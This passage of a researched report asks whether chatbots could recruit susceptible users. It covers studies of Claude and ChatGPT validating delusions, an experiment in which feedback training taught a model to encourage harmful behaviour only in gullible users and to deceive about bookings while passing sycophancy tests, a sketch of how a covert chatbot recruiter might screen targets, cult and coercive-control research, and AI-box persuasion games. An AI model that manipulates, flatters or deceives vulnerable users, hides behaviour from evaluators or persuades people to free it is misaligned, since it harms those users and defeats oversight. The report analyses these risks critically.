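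The summaries describe conversations much like those in the crisis cases. Some users suspected that relatives, colleagues or intelligence agencies were persecuting them, and Claude treated ordinary events as proof, with replies such as "CONFIRMED". Others claimed to be prophets or gods. In most groups of conversations with reality distortion, the distortion grew as the conversations went on. Claude mostly validated something the user had said or made precise claims about things nobody could know. It rarely invented the false claim outright.

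Anthropic concludes that users "are not being passively manipulated", because they ask for these replies and usually accept them. The evidence does suggest that chatbots amplify existing problems more than they create new ones. But a frightened man who asks whether he is crazy has not agreed to be misled. Under the definition of manipulation used for the chat logs, a chatbot that confirms his fears exploits a weakness even if he asked it to.

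The study also gives evidence that a minority of users are susceptible. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, and these conversations more often had the potential to distort. Signs that distortion had happened were most strongly linked to users treating Claude as an authority or being attached to it. However, the same model judged both the user's state and the effect on them from the same transcript, so a dramatic conversation might have scored high on both.

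### Why a manipulator would need only a few

Neither company measured how many users would do something for a chatbot that they would otherwise refuse to do. Recruitment could work even if that share were tiny. At a hypothetical rate of one in 10,000, a chatbot with a billion users would have 100,000 susceptible people to choose from.

Human fraudsters already send the same email to millions of people and make their money from the few who answer. But a person then has to deal with each victim, which limits how many a gang can handle. A chatbot can hold 100,000 long conversations at once, and users usually start them.

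The argument is weakest on the consequences of failure. A failed approach takes a chatbot almost no time or money, but it can expose what the chatbot is doing. If the chatbot asked every user to rent a room for it, nearly all of them would refuse, and somebody would soon post a screenshot. A chatbot recruiting in secret would therefore need to find out who was susceptible before asking for anything unusual.

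### A model that learned whom to manipulate

One experiment suggests that a model can learn this without anyone intending it to. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by another language model. Over several rounds, training made highly rated replies more likely.

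In one experiment, simulated users told a chatbot therapist about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs again. Most of them rated good advice highly, but a minority, whose written profiles suggested they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot, rated encouragement highly. Even when that minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to encourage the harmful behaviour in those users and give the others suitable advice. It learned which replies earned better ratings from each kind of user, without being told to look for gullible people. The result held when the profiles didn't say outright that the user was gullible.

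Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the change. With 2% of users gullible, the trained model scored about the same as before training, presumably because the tests didn't include the kind of user it had learned to target. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the model's test scores but did little to stop the behaviour. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a travel-booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped telling users that failed bookings had succeeded and instead learned to talk them out of booking.

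The users were simulated, with gullibility written into their profiles, and each therapy conversation was only one reply long. Real users don't come with such profiles, though a chatbot that remembers earlier conversations may have something similar. Two per cent is also 200 times the one-in-10,000 rate in the recruitment example, and a model has less to learn from when exploitable people are rarer. Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the effect weakened at smaller shares, but their results can't be extrapolated as far down as one in 10,000.

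Events since then have made parts of the experiment look more realistic. OpenAI withdrew its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' ratings, within days because it flattered people so obviously. A version that flattered only one user in 50 might have stayed in use much longer.

Anthropic's study found that real users also gave a higher share of thumbs-up than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion, in a separate sample of rated conversations. The same was true of conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. Users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, so a company that trains on their ratings would reward misleading replies.

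But ratings are only one influence on how a commercial model behaves. Sharma, McCain and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead a chatbot to take over the user's judgement, and used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to each. The chosen replies were about as likely to take over the user's judgement as the others, so the reward model neither strongly encouraged such replies nor did much to prevent them.

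### Finding one person in 10,000

A manipulator who doesn't want to wait for training to find susceptible people could try to screen for them. Suppose again that one user in 10,000 is susceptible, and that a test based on their messages detects 80% of these people and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. Among a million users, 100 are susceptible, and the test finds 80 of them. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900, which is 9,999 people. The share of flagged people who are susceptible is

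$$\frac{80}{80 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.8\%,$$

or about one in 126. OpenAI makes the same point about its own detection system, comparing it with a test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000.

About 125 of every 126 people approached would be the wrong ones, which is an obstacle for a recruiter who cares about secrecy. It is much less of an obstacle for one who cares only about cost, because the test has cut a million conversations to about 10,000.

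The same problem affects anyone trying to protect users. OpenAI's February update announced a feature that lets adults choose a trusted contact, whom ChatGPT would notify if the user seemed to need support. At this accuracy, ChatGPT would warn about 125 contacts unnecessarily for every one it warned correctly, and it would miss 20 of the 100 people at risk.

A long conversation could improve the odds because the system can test the same person many times. If the tests were independent and equally accurate, requiring every test to flag the user would give these results.

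| Tests, all positive | Susceptible people left | Other people left | Share who are susceptible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 2 | 64 | 100 | 39% |
| 3 | 51 | 1 | 98% |

In practice, repeated tests of the same user wouldn't be independent. A novelist who discusses a character's visions on Monday will probably do so again on Tuesday. If one in ten of the people wrongly flagged were like that and triggered the test every time, about 1,000 of them would remain after three tests, and only about 5% of everyone still flagged would be susceptible. Anthropic's ratings included false positives of this kind. The system that searched for users who treated Claude as their master also flagged people who had told Claude to call *them* "Master".

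The test in the example is 80 times as likely to flag a susceptible person as anyone else, and a test that good may not exist. In the conspiracy trials by Costello and colleagues, the quarter of people who looked most persuadable from their characteristics changed their beliefs only about twice as much as the quarter who looked least persuadable. Medical records may not help much either, since Лищук reported that the Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis did not stand out on the classic risk factors.

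However, a chatbot can also learn about a user by asking for small things. It might suggest that he keep a conversation to himself, buy a particular notebook or skip a family dinner, and see what he does. Someone who does all three is a much better target than someone who only sounds lonely. The novelist would probably refuse to skip the dinner, and his refusal wouldn't expose the chatbot's intent, since each request is too ordinary to report. But nobody has shown that small requests identify people who would later agree to a dangerous one.

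Anthropic says its safeguards work mainly on single exchanges and so may miss patterns that develop over time. A safety system that tracked users across conversations could detect a chatbot repeatedly asking someone for favours, but it would also have to keep a close record of people's private lives.

### Would people in crisis be useful to a recruiter?

Finding susceptible people would achieve little for a recruiter if they couldn't carry out a task. Many of the people in the crisis cases would have made poor helpers, because some were in hospital within days and others acted on things that didn't exist, as Jonathan Gavalas did according to his father. People in a psychotic episode may stop sleeping, frighten their relatives and attract the police, and their delusions can change in ways a recruiter didn't plan.

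One reply is that some of those affected held responsible jobs. The woman who thought she could talk to her dead brother was a medical professional, and Dennis Biesma was an IT consultant. Sophie Rottenberg, whose case NPR describes, was a public health policy analyst until she left her job in 2024. She confided in a ChatGPT "therapist" for months and hid how ill she was from her parents, her best friend and her human therapist before she died by suicide in February 2025. Anthropic's summaries of severely vulnerable users also describe many as still employed.

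This shows that people can function outwardly while in serious trouble, and that some can keep a secret for months, but not that they would have been competent at a task set by someone else. Biesma's project was an expensive failure. Rottenberg's secrecy probably came from her illness, and nothing in NPR's reporting suggests that the chatbot asked her to keep the secret.

The other reply, that some harms need very little skill, is stronger. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother without an elaborate plan. An employee can approve a payment, plug in a device or share a password in under a minute, and needs to be trusted at work only until then. The objection applies better to tasks that require weeks of discretion, such as running a laboratory or handling money for a group.

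A recruiter might also do better with people who aren't in crisis. In Anthropic's study, some users sent partners and relatives messages that Claude had written, often word for word. They were following instructions, although for their own goals. Many regretted it immediately, and they rated these conversations well below average. Users who had adopted a false belief mostly kept it and continued to rate their conversations highly. If that pattern holds for requests that serve someone else's goal, a recruiter who supplied a script would get one task done, while one who instilled a false belief could keep the person cooperating.

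## Cult recruitment, coercive control and the dispute over brainwashing

Researchers have argued since the 1950s about how well prison camps and cults succeeded in changing people's beliefs. A cult is the closest human equivalent of the recruiter in the recruitment model, because it finds a few people among many, changes what they believe and puts them to work. Researchers also disagreed about how much of the change was due to the recruiter and how much to what the recruit was like beforehand, and the chatbot cases raise the same question.

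### Prisoners in Korea and China

The writer Edward Hunter brought the word "brainwashing" into English in 1951, from a Chinese phrase for cleansing the mind. It soon suggested a scientific method of erasing someone's beliefs and replacing them with new ones. In 1953 the US Army sent Edgar Schein, one of its research psychologists, to help examine American prisoners of war returning from Korea. According to *Coercive Persuasion* (Schein, Schneier and Barker, 1961), he concluded that the Chinese indoctrination had not been very effective, and that the captors had got most of their collaboration by breaking up the prisoners' social structure, without changing anyone's ideology. Only about 21 of the American prisoners refused to go home.

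A few American civilians whom China had imprisoned during the Korean War seemed to be more genuine converts. On their release, some told reporters that they had been spies and that the authorities had treated them leniently. There was no evidence that they had spied, and their imprisonment had been brutal. Schein and two colleagues interviewed 15 people who had been through the full process, some of whom had resisted it.

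Schein and colleagues dropped the word "brainwashing" in favour of "coercive persuasion". The captors had subjected prisoners to intense and prolonged persuasion in a place they could not leave, and so the prisoners "were coerced into allowing themselves to be persuaded". The captors relied mainly on a small group of fellow prisoners, further along in their own reform, who tried to persuade the newcomer. Schein explained how the prisoners changed with a model by the psychologist Kurt Lewin, in which a person's existing beliefs loosen ("unfreezing"), change, and then settle again ("refreezing"). Schein recalls in *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory* that the other theories of attitude change available at the time seemed trivial beside what the prisoners had undergone.

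Schein and colleagues studied fifteen people chosen because they had experienced the method at its most intense, so the study can't show how often the method works. They asked readers to treat their conclusions as hypotheses. Their definition also depends on physical confinement, and much of the later dispute was about whether the idea still applies to people who are free to leave.

### Lifton's eight features

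Robert Lifton, a psychiatrist who interviewed Chinese defectors and expelled Westerners in Hong Kong, described the same programme under its Chinese name, "thought reform". In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (Lifton, 1961), he identified eight features for judging any environment that people compare to brainwashing.

| Feature | What it meant |
|---|---|
| Milieu control | The authorities control what a person hears, reads and says, and eventually what he admits to himself |
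| Mystical manipulation | Leaders arrange events that seem to happen spontaneously, in the name of a higher purpose |
| Demand for purity | Everything is either good or evil, and nobody is ever pure enough |
| Cult of confession | People must keep confessing, even to things they have not done |
| Sacred science | The doctrine is beyond moral question and also claims scientific precision |
| Loading the language | Stock phrases such as "bourgeois mentality" end an argument before it starts |
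| Doctrine over person | When someone's experience contradicts the doctrine, the experience has to give way |
| Dispensing of existence | The group decides who counts as a person and who does not |

Readers can easily misuse the table as a checklist. Lifton warned that "facile comparisons can be misleading", because no environment has all eight features completely and many moderate ones have a few. A strict boarding school, for example, might have three or four.

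He also did not think that pressure alone changes people. He wrote that outside forces activate and manipulate a person's existing impulses towards change, and could do little without those impulses. His view is close to what this report calls amplification, even though brainwashing theorists cited his work more than any other psychiatrist's.

### From prisons to cults

In November 1978 more than 900 members of the People's Temple, a religious group led by Jim Jones, died at Jonestown, their settlement in Guyana. *Religious Movements* (Barker, 1986) describes how parents and children lined up to drink cyanide in a suicide ritual that the community had rehearsed several times. Nearly 300 of the dead were under 17, and several people had been shot while trying to escape. Many observers thought that only some kind of mind control could explain the deaths.

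Some families had already been acting on that theory. From the early 1970s they hired "deprogrammers," sometimes for tens of thousands of dollars, to kidnap adult relatives who had joined new religions and hold them until they renounced their faith.

Margaret Singer, a clinical psychologist who had worked with Schein on the Korean prisoners, became the best-known advocate of the theory. In *The process of brainwashing*, she describes a couple in a West Virginia cult who had once been good citizens and loving parents. Their 23-month-old son had allegedly hit or pushed the leader's grandchild. The leader told them that nobody would go to heaven unless they made him apologise. His father beat him with a wooden board for more than two and a half hours while his mother was in the room, and the boy allegedly died as a result.

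If Singer's account is right, the couple did something terrible because someone else wanted it done. Hardly any of the people in the chatbot cases did that. *Attacks on Peripheral vs Central Elements of Self* (Ofshe and Singer, 1986) describes how an organisation can turn a recruit into a "highly deployable agent" who will act this way for someone else. The organisation has to get him to accept its view of the world, have other members watch him and report back, and reward or punish him for what he does. Only the first of these is a matter of persuasion, since the other two require other people and some power over the recruit.

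Supporters of the brainwashing theory admitted that cults rarely locked anyone in. *Extreme Influence*, an encyclopedia entry, argues that the similarities between programmes with and without confinement matter more than their differences. The similarities it lists include attacks on the person's sense of self, peer pressure, bonds with the people in charge, and control over who talks to whom.

### The critics, the APA and the courts

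Sociologists mostly rejected the brainwashing theory. In *A critique of brainwashing claims*, James Richardson calls brainwashing an "appealing alternative explanation" for why young people joined new religions. A parent may find it less painful to think that someone captured his daughter than that she chose to leave. Thomas Robbins, another sociologist, and Dick Anthony, a forensic psychologist, objected that the theory treated religious conversion as a medical condition. Anthony also argued that the research on prisoners, which supporters cited as the theory's foundation, didn't support it.

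The evidence from former members was seriously flawed because proponents of the brainwashing theory relied heavily on people who had been deprogrammed. Barker reports that these people repeatedly gave much harsher accounts than members who had left on their own. Their deprogrammers had spent days teaching them what had happened to them. Accounts of conversion also grew more selective over time.

People who describe a chatbot crisis after joining a support group, or after reading about similar cases, may also have learned what such accounts usually contain. But chatbot researchers have a major advantage over cult researchers, because chat logs preserve what each side wrote at the time, while conversations inside cults generally went unrecorded.

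In 1983 the American Psychological Association (APA) asked Singer to lead a task force on deceptive and indirect methods of persuasion. An APA board rejected the task force's report in 1987 for lacking scientific rigour. The board also said it did not have enough information to take a position on the issue, which people who cite the rejection as proof that brainwashing is a myth tend to leave out.

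Three years later Steven Fishman, charged with mail fraud in a federal court in California, tried to argue that the Church of Scientology had affected his mind through thought reform. The judge refused to let Singer and the sociologist Richard Ofshe testify about the theory, because scientists did not generally accept it as applied to religious groups. The ruling made such testimony much harder to use in American courts. Like the APA's decision, it concerned how well established the theory was, not how much a cult can influence people.

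### Zablocki and the cost of leaving

In the late 1990s, the sociologist Benjamin Zablocki defended a narrower version of the idea. He conceded that brainwashing does not explain why people join cults, but argued that it can explain why some of them don't leave. Members who have rebuilt their friendships, beliefs and identity around a group would lose all of that by leaving. If the group has made that loss great enough, it can keep them without physically confining them.

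His version avoids many of the objections to Singer's because it allows for people joining freely and does not require the method to work on everyone. It is also testable, at least in principle, because members of a group that increases what they would lose by leaving should find it harder to go than members of a similar group that doesn't. Testing it is difficult because a happy member and a trapped one can look the same from outside, since both stay.

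### Barker's count of workshop guests

The most influential evidence against irresistible mind control came from a study of the Unification Church by Eileen Barker, a sociologist at the London School of Economics (not the Barker who worked with Schein). The press called the church's members Moonies, after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. In *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (Barker, 2011), she recalls that the church invited her to study it and that she took about two years to obtain independent funding and a complete list of its British members. She interviewed a random sample of them, usually for eight hours or more, and lived in the church's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers, a data archive, lists questionnaires from 224 members and 217 workshop guests, along with information on 1,621 people who applied to attend a workshop.

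The brainwashing supposedly happened at the workshops. Hosts kept guests company every moment and showered them with compliments, a practice known as love-bombing. *The Making of a Moonie*, Barker's 1984 book on the church, has a chapter whose title names love-bombing alongside deception and environmental control. A 1984 review in The Spectator repeats Barker's report that someone in Liverpool told her she had a beautiful nose.

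Barker followed more than 1,000 people who agreed to attend a residential workshop in the London area in 1979. Of these, 90% did not join, and most of those who did left by their own choice within two years. According to The Spectator, 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were full-time members two years later. Barker concluded that the church's techniques were "neither irresistible nor irreversible".

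She reasons that the difference between the joiners and the rest must lie partly in the people, because the guests heard much the same lectures and received much the same flattery, yet nine in ten went home. *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), an American study by the psychiatrist Marc Galanter, points to one such difference. Of 104 people who started a 21-day sequence of workshops, the 9% who eventually joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out late.

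### What low uptake does and does not show

Barker's numbers rule out a technique that works on everybody, but they don't show that the workshops had no effect on the people who joined. Similarly, most people can eat peanuts safely, but peanuts still cause a reaction in people who are allergic. The workshops selected the people they could influence and also influenced them. Without the Unification Church, the 100 recruits in the example might have joined another group or none, but they would hardly have concluded on their own that Sun Myung Moon was the Messiah.

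How small the uptake looks depends on who counts as exposed. A passage quoted in Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie* puts the share of all visitors to a Moonie centre who were still members two years later at less than one in 200, although other figures in the passage don't match Barker's. In Galanter's study the share was 9% of those who started. But 71% dropped out after the first two days, so among the 29% who chose to go on, about three in ten joined:

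$$\frac{9}{29} \approx 31\%$$

The same church can therefore have a success rate of half a per cent or of 31%, and both can be correct.

Chatbots are clearly not irresistible. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Even if ChatGPT had caused every one of those cases, more than 999 users in 1,000 would have shown no such signs that week. This low rate counts in favour of selection, the view that the people affected were already susceptible, as the low recruitment rate did for the Moonies.

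But Barker's argument relied on everyone at a workshop having had roughly the same experience, and ChatGPT's users haven't. One asks for a recipe, while another spends 14 hours a day on a theory of physics with a chatbot that praises every step. The recipe user has no more resisted persuasion than someone who walked past a Moonie selling flowers. The equivalent of the workshop guests would be people who spent weeks in long, flattering conversations about themselves or their ideas. If one in 100 of those people came to harm, it would not be visible in the weekly figure for all users, and nobody outside the companies can count how many such users there are.

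Barker also found that the public greatly overestimated the church's size. When she said on the radio that Britain had fewer than 150 Moonies, indignant listeners insisted that there were far more. Members sold flowers and handed out leaflets in busy streets, so a few of them could seem like many. Newspaper stories might likewise make chatbot crises seem more common than they are. But unlike Moonies in the street, a chatbot user may hide his conversations even from his wife, so the public could also be underestimating the number of crises.

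### Coercive control

In *Coercive Control* (2007), the sociologist Evan Stark described a form of domination that requires neither imprisonment nor indoctrination. He argued that police and courts looked for separate assaults and so missed the pattern that trapped many abused women. The abuser cuts his partner off from friends and relatives, checks where she has been, controls the money, and makes rules about small things such as what she wears or how long the shopping should take. He may rarely hit her, because the threat is enough. Stark regarded the loss of liberty as the central harm. England and Wales made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in 2015.

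An abuser can control his victim without changing what she believes. She may know that her sister is not a bad influence and stop phoning her anyway, because a call would lead to a night of shouting. The Chinese similarly controlled the behaviour of American prisoners in the Korean War without converting them.

A chatbot, by contrast, cannot shout, take away the car keys or wait outside someone's office, so a user follows its suggestions only as long as he trusts it or wants to please it. Jonathan Gavalas allegedly drove to the airport because he believed what Gemini had told him about a truck. Depending on belief is a weakness for a recruiter, because a recruit who stops believing has no other reason to obey. It might also be an advantage, because a man acting on his own convictions has no reason to ask anyone for help.

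### What the chatbot cases share with these models

| Feature | Thought reform in prison | Cult | Controlling partner | Chatbot crises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Captors impose it | Members fill the recruit's time and watch his contacts | Partner punishes contact | Mostly a result of long hours; some messages allegedly discouraged contact |
| Flattery | Little; captors rely on guilt | Heavy at first | Often heavy at first | Continual |
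| Constant contact | Cellmates, day and night | Members at the guest's side | Calls and checks | Available at any hour, but the user starts it |
| Private vocabulary | Party jargon | Church jargon | Not essential | Often invented in the conversation |
| A group | Yes | Yes | Not necessarily | No |
| Someone with an aim | The Party | The leader | The partner | Usually nobody |
| Penalty for leaving | Leaving is impossible | Loss of friends, home or salvation | Threats or violence | Loss of a companion and a mission |

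Isolation appears in both cult and chatbot cases, but its source is usually different. The New York Review of Books describes Chris Edwards, a former Moonie, whose hosts let him phone home only while another member listened in. Nobody monitored Tom Millar or Dennis Biesma in this way as they drifted away from their families while typing to chatbots. The closest parallel to a controller cutting someone off is the Raines' allegation that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his mother. Galanter's finding also suggests that isolation may come first, since people with weak ties may be more likely to join a cult, and perhaps also to talk to a chatbot all night.

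At a cult workshop, flattery leads to a request, and guests who have received so much warmth find it awkward to refuse to stay for the next session. In the chatbot cases, the request usually came from the user, who wanted more reassurance. According to Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues, ChatGPT told Allan Brooks more than 50 times that his discovery was real, as he kept asking. When he asked whether it was just hyping him up, it answered "Not at all." A cult recruiter might have reassured him less, since recruits who already feel perfect don't need the cult.

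The private vocabulary is a more striking parallel. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that ChatGPT told Eugene Torres he was one of the "Breakers", souls placed in false systems to wake them from within, and called ketamine a "temporary pattern liberator". The loaded phrases Lifton described worked by closing off questions, and this one could do the same. Someone who wonders whether he is taking too much ketamine might ask a doctor, but he may be less likely to ask if he thinks of the drug as a pattern liberator that a Breaker needs. ChatGPT similarly told Brooks that he was suffering from "impact trauma" rather than a delusion. But party jargon bound a Chinese prisoner to everyone else who used it. No other person used Torres's vocabulary, so it would have isolated him further without giving him any comrades.

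Two more of Lifton's features fit in part. Lifton thought a sacred science attracted people because it joined logic to mystical insight, and a theory of everything offers the same combination when it is written in equations and treats its discoverer as chosen. Users also confess a great deal to chatbots, but no chatbot in these cases gathered other people to shame the user, as the group in a Chinese prison did to a prisoner who confessed.

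### What they lack

The biggest element missing from the chatbot cases is the group. Cellmates were Schein's main explanation for how the prisoners changed, and two of Ofshe and Singer's three ingredients depend on other people. Lifton compared the Chinese system with the telescreen in George Orwell's *1984*, a device that watches people in their homes, and judged that human informers reached deeper into a person than a machine could. He could not have had chatbots in mind, and the telescreen did not offer sympathetic conversation. Still, a user who tells his chatbot that he will quit his job can decide not to the next morning without anyone reporting him.

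The chatbot cases also lack a leader with aims. In what Lifton called mystical manipulation, leaders arrange events to look spontaneous. The chatbot cases often include seemingly miraculous events that nobody planned. Gavalas photographed a licence plate, Gemini allegedly claimed to have checked it, and the story grew. This may feel the same to the person experiencing it, but a cult leader directs followers towards something he wants, such as money, labour or obedience, and corrects those who stray.

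Nobody threatens a user who closes the app, but the penalties for leaving that Zablocki describes are mostly internal. A user who concludes that the chatbot was wrong may lose a companion and the belief that he matters to the universe, and then has to face the money he spent and the marriage he neglected. That could explain why some people kept going after they began to suspect sycophancy. These penalties do not always keep people from leaving, since Brooks gave up his discovery and most of Barker's recruits left within two years. A good measure of this would be how many heavy users in long, flattering conversations stop without anyone intervening.

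Some commentators have already applied the cult label to chatbots. A podcast episode from May 2026, *Part Two: How AI Chatbots Became Cult Leaders*, argues that chatbots appeal to people's wish to be special. According to its summary, they foster cult-like dynamics "inadvertently". That qualifier weakens the title's claim considerably, because leading a cult involves knowing that one has followers.

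World Ecology (2026) speculates that each user may come to form a closed pair with a chatbot, a "unique AI–echo dyad". Delusions would then be harder to define, because psychiatrists partly judge a belief by whether the person's community shares it. Such a pair would be like a cult of two that needs no leader. But most people in the chatbot cases still had families who did not share their beliefs, and this disagreement was often how others noticed the problem. Their beliefs could still be judged against the community's, even though they had stopped doing so themselves.

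### Folie à deux as a rival comparison

Psychiatrists have described something close to a cult of two since the nineteenth century. In folie à deux, or shared delusional disorder, one person develops a delusion and passes it to another, typically a relative who lives with them and sees few other people. Neither has to intend harm. This comparison fits the chatbot cases better than cults do, because those cases involve no group and no deliberate aim. It also explains the isolation, since a shared delusion survives best when nobody else is around to question it.

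Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, used it to guide treatment. Their patient was a 19-year-old man who believed that coded messages in online media were guiding him on a mission and avoided drinking water for fear of "dissolving the messages". After six weeks on an antipsychotic he had improved little, and his parents noticed that he was becoming more secretive. A peer-support worker gained his trust and learned that he spent several hours a day with a chatbot he called Noah, "the only person that understands me". Noah had repeatedly agreed with him that "all chemicals are poisons" and encouraged him to skip doses.

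The team told him they were worried that Noah's advice had put his health at risk, but didn't argue with him about whether Noah was right. In weekly sessions, they explained that chatbots are sycophantic programs rather than clinicians. They switched him, with his agreement, to a long-acting injection so he no longer had to decide every day whether to take a pill. He deleted his chat history, turned off the chatbot's memory and joined a social group that met in person. Over about three months his delusions weakened somewhat, and he began to complain that the chatbot had misled him.

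Barker's findings on deprogramming support the gentle approach. Adult children whose parents had kidnapped them to deprogram them often returned to the movement more fanatical than before and no longer trusted their parents. Relatives who shout at someone to break a chatbot's influence might get the same result.

The case is harder to use as evidence of the chatbot's effect. His stability closely followed the injections, which suggests that the medicine accounted for much of it. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas also allow that he may have skipped doses for other reasons, such as not accepting that he was ill. He had his delusions before anyone knew about Noah, and nothing in the report suggests that Noah supplied them. In terms of folie à deux, he was the first person and the chatbot was the second, who went along with him. The chatbot's agreement still mattered because it turned his general suspicion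 of chemicals into missed doses.

The comparison fails in one important respect, because the second person in a folie à deux comes to believe the delusion all the time and may defend it to strangers. A chatbot can agree in one conversation that a man is a prophet and, in a new one, tell his neighbour that the man should see a doctor. Brooks found a second chatbot that questioned his claims, but someone whose only companion shares the delusion can rarely get a second opinion.

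Folie à deux suggests a test. Psychiatrists have traditionally separated the two people, expecting the delusion to fade in the person who acquired it from the other and persist in the person who had it first. If a chatbot had induced a user's delusion, taking the chatbot away should weaken the belief, and if it had only amplified an illness, the belief should largely remain. Separating people does not always produce the expected result, and with chatbots the test is rarely done on its own, because a family that takes away the phone usually also takes the person to hospital, where doctors start an antipsychotic.

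## Earlier predictions that AI would talk people into acting

Several people warned, some of them decades before the chatbot crises, that talking to a computer could change what people believe or lead them to act on its behalf. Their warnings are a harder test than the comparisons with cults and folie à deux, which came after the crises had begun, because the people who made the predictions couldn't adjust them to fit the facts.

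### A simple program and a secretary

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA, a program that picked out key words in what the user typed and used them to form a reply, often a question. Its best-known script, DOCTOR, imitated a psychotherapist. In his 1966 paper, *A computer program for the study of natural language communication*, Weizenbaum expected people to lose their awe of such programs once someone explained how they worked, but he also noted that some people were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA wasn't human.

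Ten years later, Weizenbaum was more worried. Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the computer scientist behind the world’s first chatbot dedicated his life* quotes his 1976 conclusion that very short exposures to a simple program "could induce powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". One of his examples, quoted in the Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, was his secretary. She had watched him work on the program for months and surely knew it was only a computer program, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room.

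Weizenbaum's secretary may have typed something personal that she didn't want her employer to read, and wanting privacy is not a delusion in the psychiatric sense. The story is better evidence that people will confide in a program even when they know what it is. Still, Weizenbaum was claiming that a program could induce delusions in ordinary people, almost 50 years before people began to interpret the crisis cases the same way.

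### The AI in the box

Later writers worried about AI far more capable than any human. One proposal was to keep such a system on sealed hardware, with only a text link to its programmers, until they were sure it was safe. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, replied that it would persuade someone to let it out. When people told him that nothing it said could make them do that, he offered to play the AI and try to persuade them.

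The other player was the gatekeeper, who had sole power to release the AI. They talked in a private text channel for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide in advance never to give in and could refuse for any reason or none. Yudkowsky agreed to pay the gatekeeper if the AI was still in its box at the end. The stake was $10 against Nathan Russell in March 2002 and $20 against David McFadzean that July.

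Yudkowsky won both games. He then wrote fuller rules, and says he had already followed the ones for the AI player. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the wrong words doesn't count as a release. The gatekeeper must keep talking and may not consult friends. In his essay *Shut up and do the impossible!*, he describes three more games against people who had offered much larger stakes, in the thousands of dollars. He won one and lost two, then stopped because he didn't like the person he became when he started losing.

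Nobody else can read the conversations, because the rules let the players reveal only the outcome unless both agree to say more. Yudkowsky wanted to stop people from reading a transcript and deciding they would have held out. The secrecy also hides why the gatekeepers gave in. The first two may have been persuaded much as a real guard would be, or they may have thought a real guard would give in and played the part that way, since it cost them only $10 or $20. The third had offered a much larger stake, but Yudkowsky thought the later players were curious rather than convinced they could hold out.

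Yudkowsky fairly calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", since three wins in five games are compatible with a true success rate of about 15% to 95%. The games still count against the claim that someone who has resolved to refuse will always succeed, at least when little is at stake.

### Bostrom and Altman

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a more general version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading group's notes on one chapter, he listed "superpowers" that would matter to an AI trying to take control of the world. One was social manipulation, which the AI could use to escape human control. He also thought that an AI might be much better at some skills than others, so one that was good at AI research could later improve its own social skills. A commenter in the same discussion suggested the reverse, a version of the recruitment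 model in which an AI with enough social skill could get human AI researchers to help it.

The University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces an October 2023 post in which Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, expected AI to achieve "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence" and warned of "some very strange outcomes". The first prediction has held up fairly well, because chatbots have since beaten champion debaters in text conversations, although mainly by making more claims faster. The second is too vague to judge because he gave no examples. It could cover a man applying to be pope with a chatbot's help, but also many other things.

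Altman was more specific in October 2025, in an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen, *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (Conversations with Tyler, 2025). He called psychosis linked to chatbots "a very tiny thing, but not a zero thing". He was more worried that a single model talking to the whole world might subtly convince people of something without anyone intending it. Cowen replied that, as a professor, he found people hard to persuade. Altman's worry is a form of the mass persuasion model in which nobody directs the persuasion. It deserves less credit as a prediction because he had already seen the 2025 crises, and he has a commercial interest in calling them tiny.

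### An engineer, a columnist and a forum writer

Some of what Weizenbaum and Yudkowsky described happened before the crisis cases became news. Blake Lemoine, an engineer in Google's Responsible AI group, began talking to the company's chatbot LaMDA in the autumn of 2021 to test whether it produced hate speech. Tiku (2022) reports in *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* that he noticed LaMDA writing about its rights and pressed further. LaMDA changed his mind about one of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, and he became convinced that it was a person.

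Google's managers looked into Lemoine's claim and rejected it. He invited a lawyer to represent LaMDA and spoke to a representative of the House Judiciary Committee. Google put him on leave for breaking its confidentiality policy and later fired him. In *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022), Lemoine said that LaMDA had asked him for a lawyer, that he had invited one to his house, and that LaMDA had "chosen" to hire the lawyer.

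If Lemoine's account is right, he did what a chatbot asked, against his employer's wishes, and lost his job as a result. As a tester inside the company, he resembles Yudkowsky's gatekeeper more than anyone in the later cases does. But he didn't resist, and he may have been unusually open to the idea that LaMDA was a person. He was an ordained mystic Christian priest who had studied the occult, and he told Tiku that he had reached that conclusion as a priest, not as a scientist. The interview that Lemoine (2022) published as *Is LaMDA Sentient?* combines several sessions and edits some of his prompts, so it is an imperfect record of who led the conversation.

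When Tiku asked LaMDA whether it thought of itself as a person, it said no. Lemoine explained that it was telling her what she wanted to hear, because she had never treated it like a person. This describes sycophancy well, but he doesn't seem to have considered that sycophancy might also explain what LaMDA had told him.

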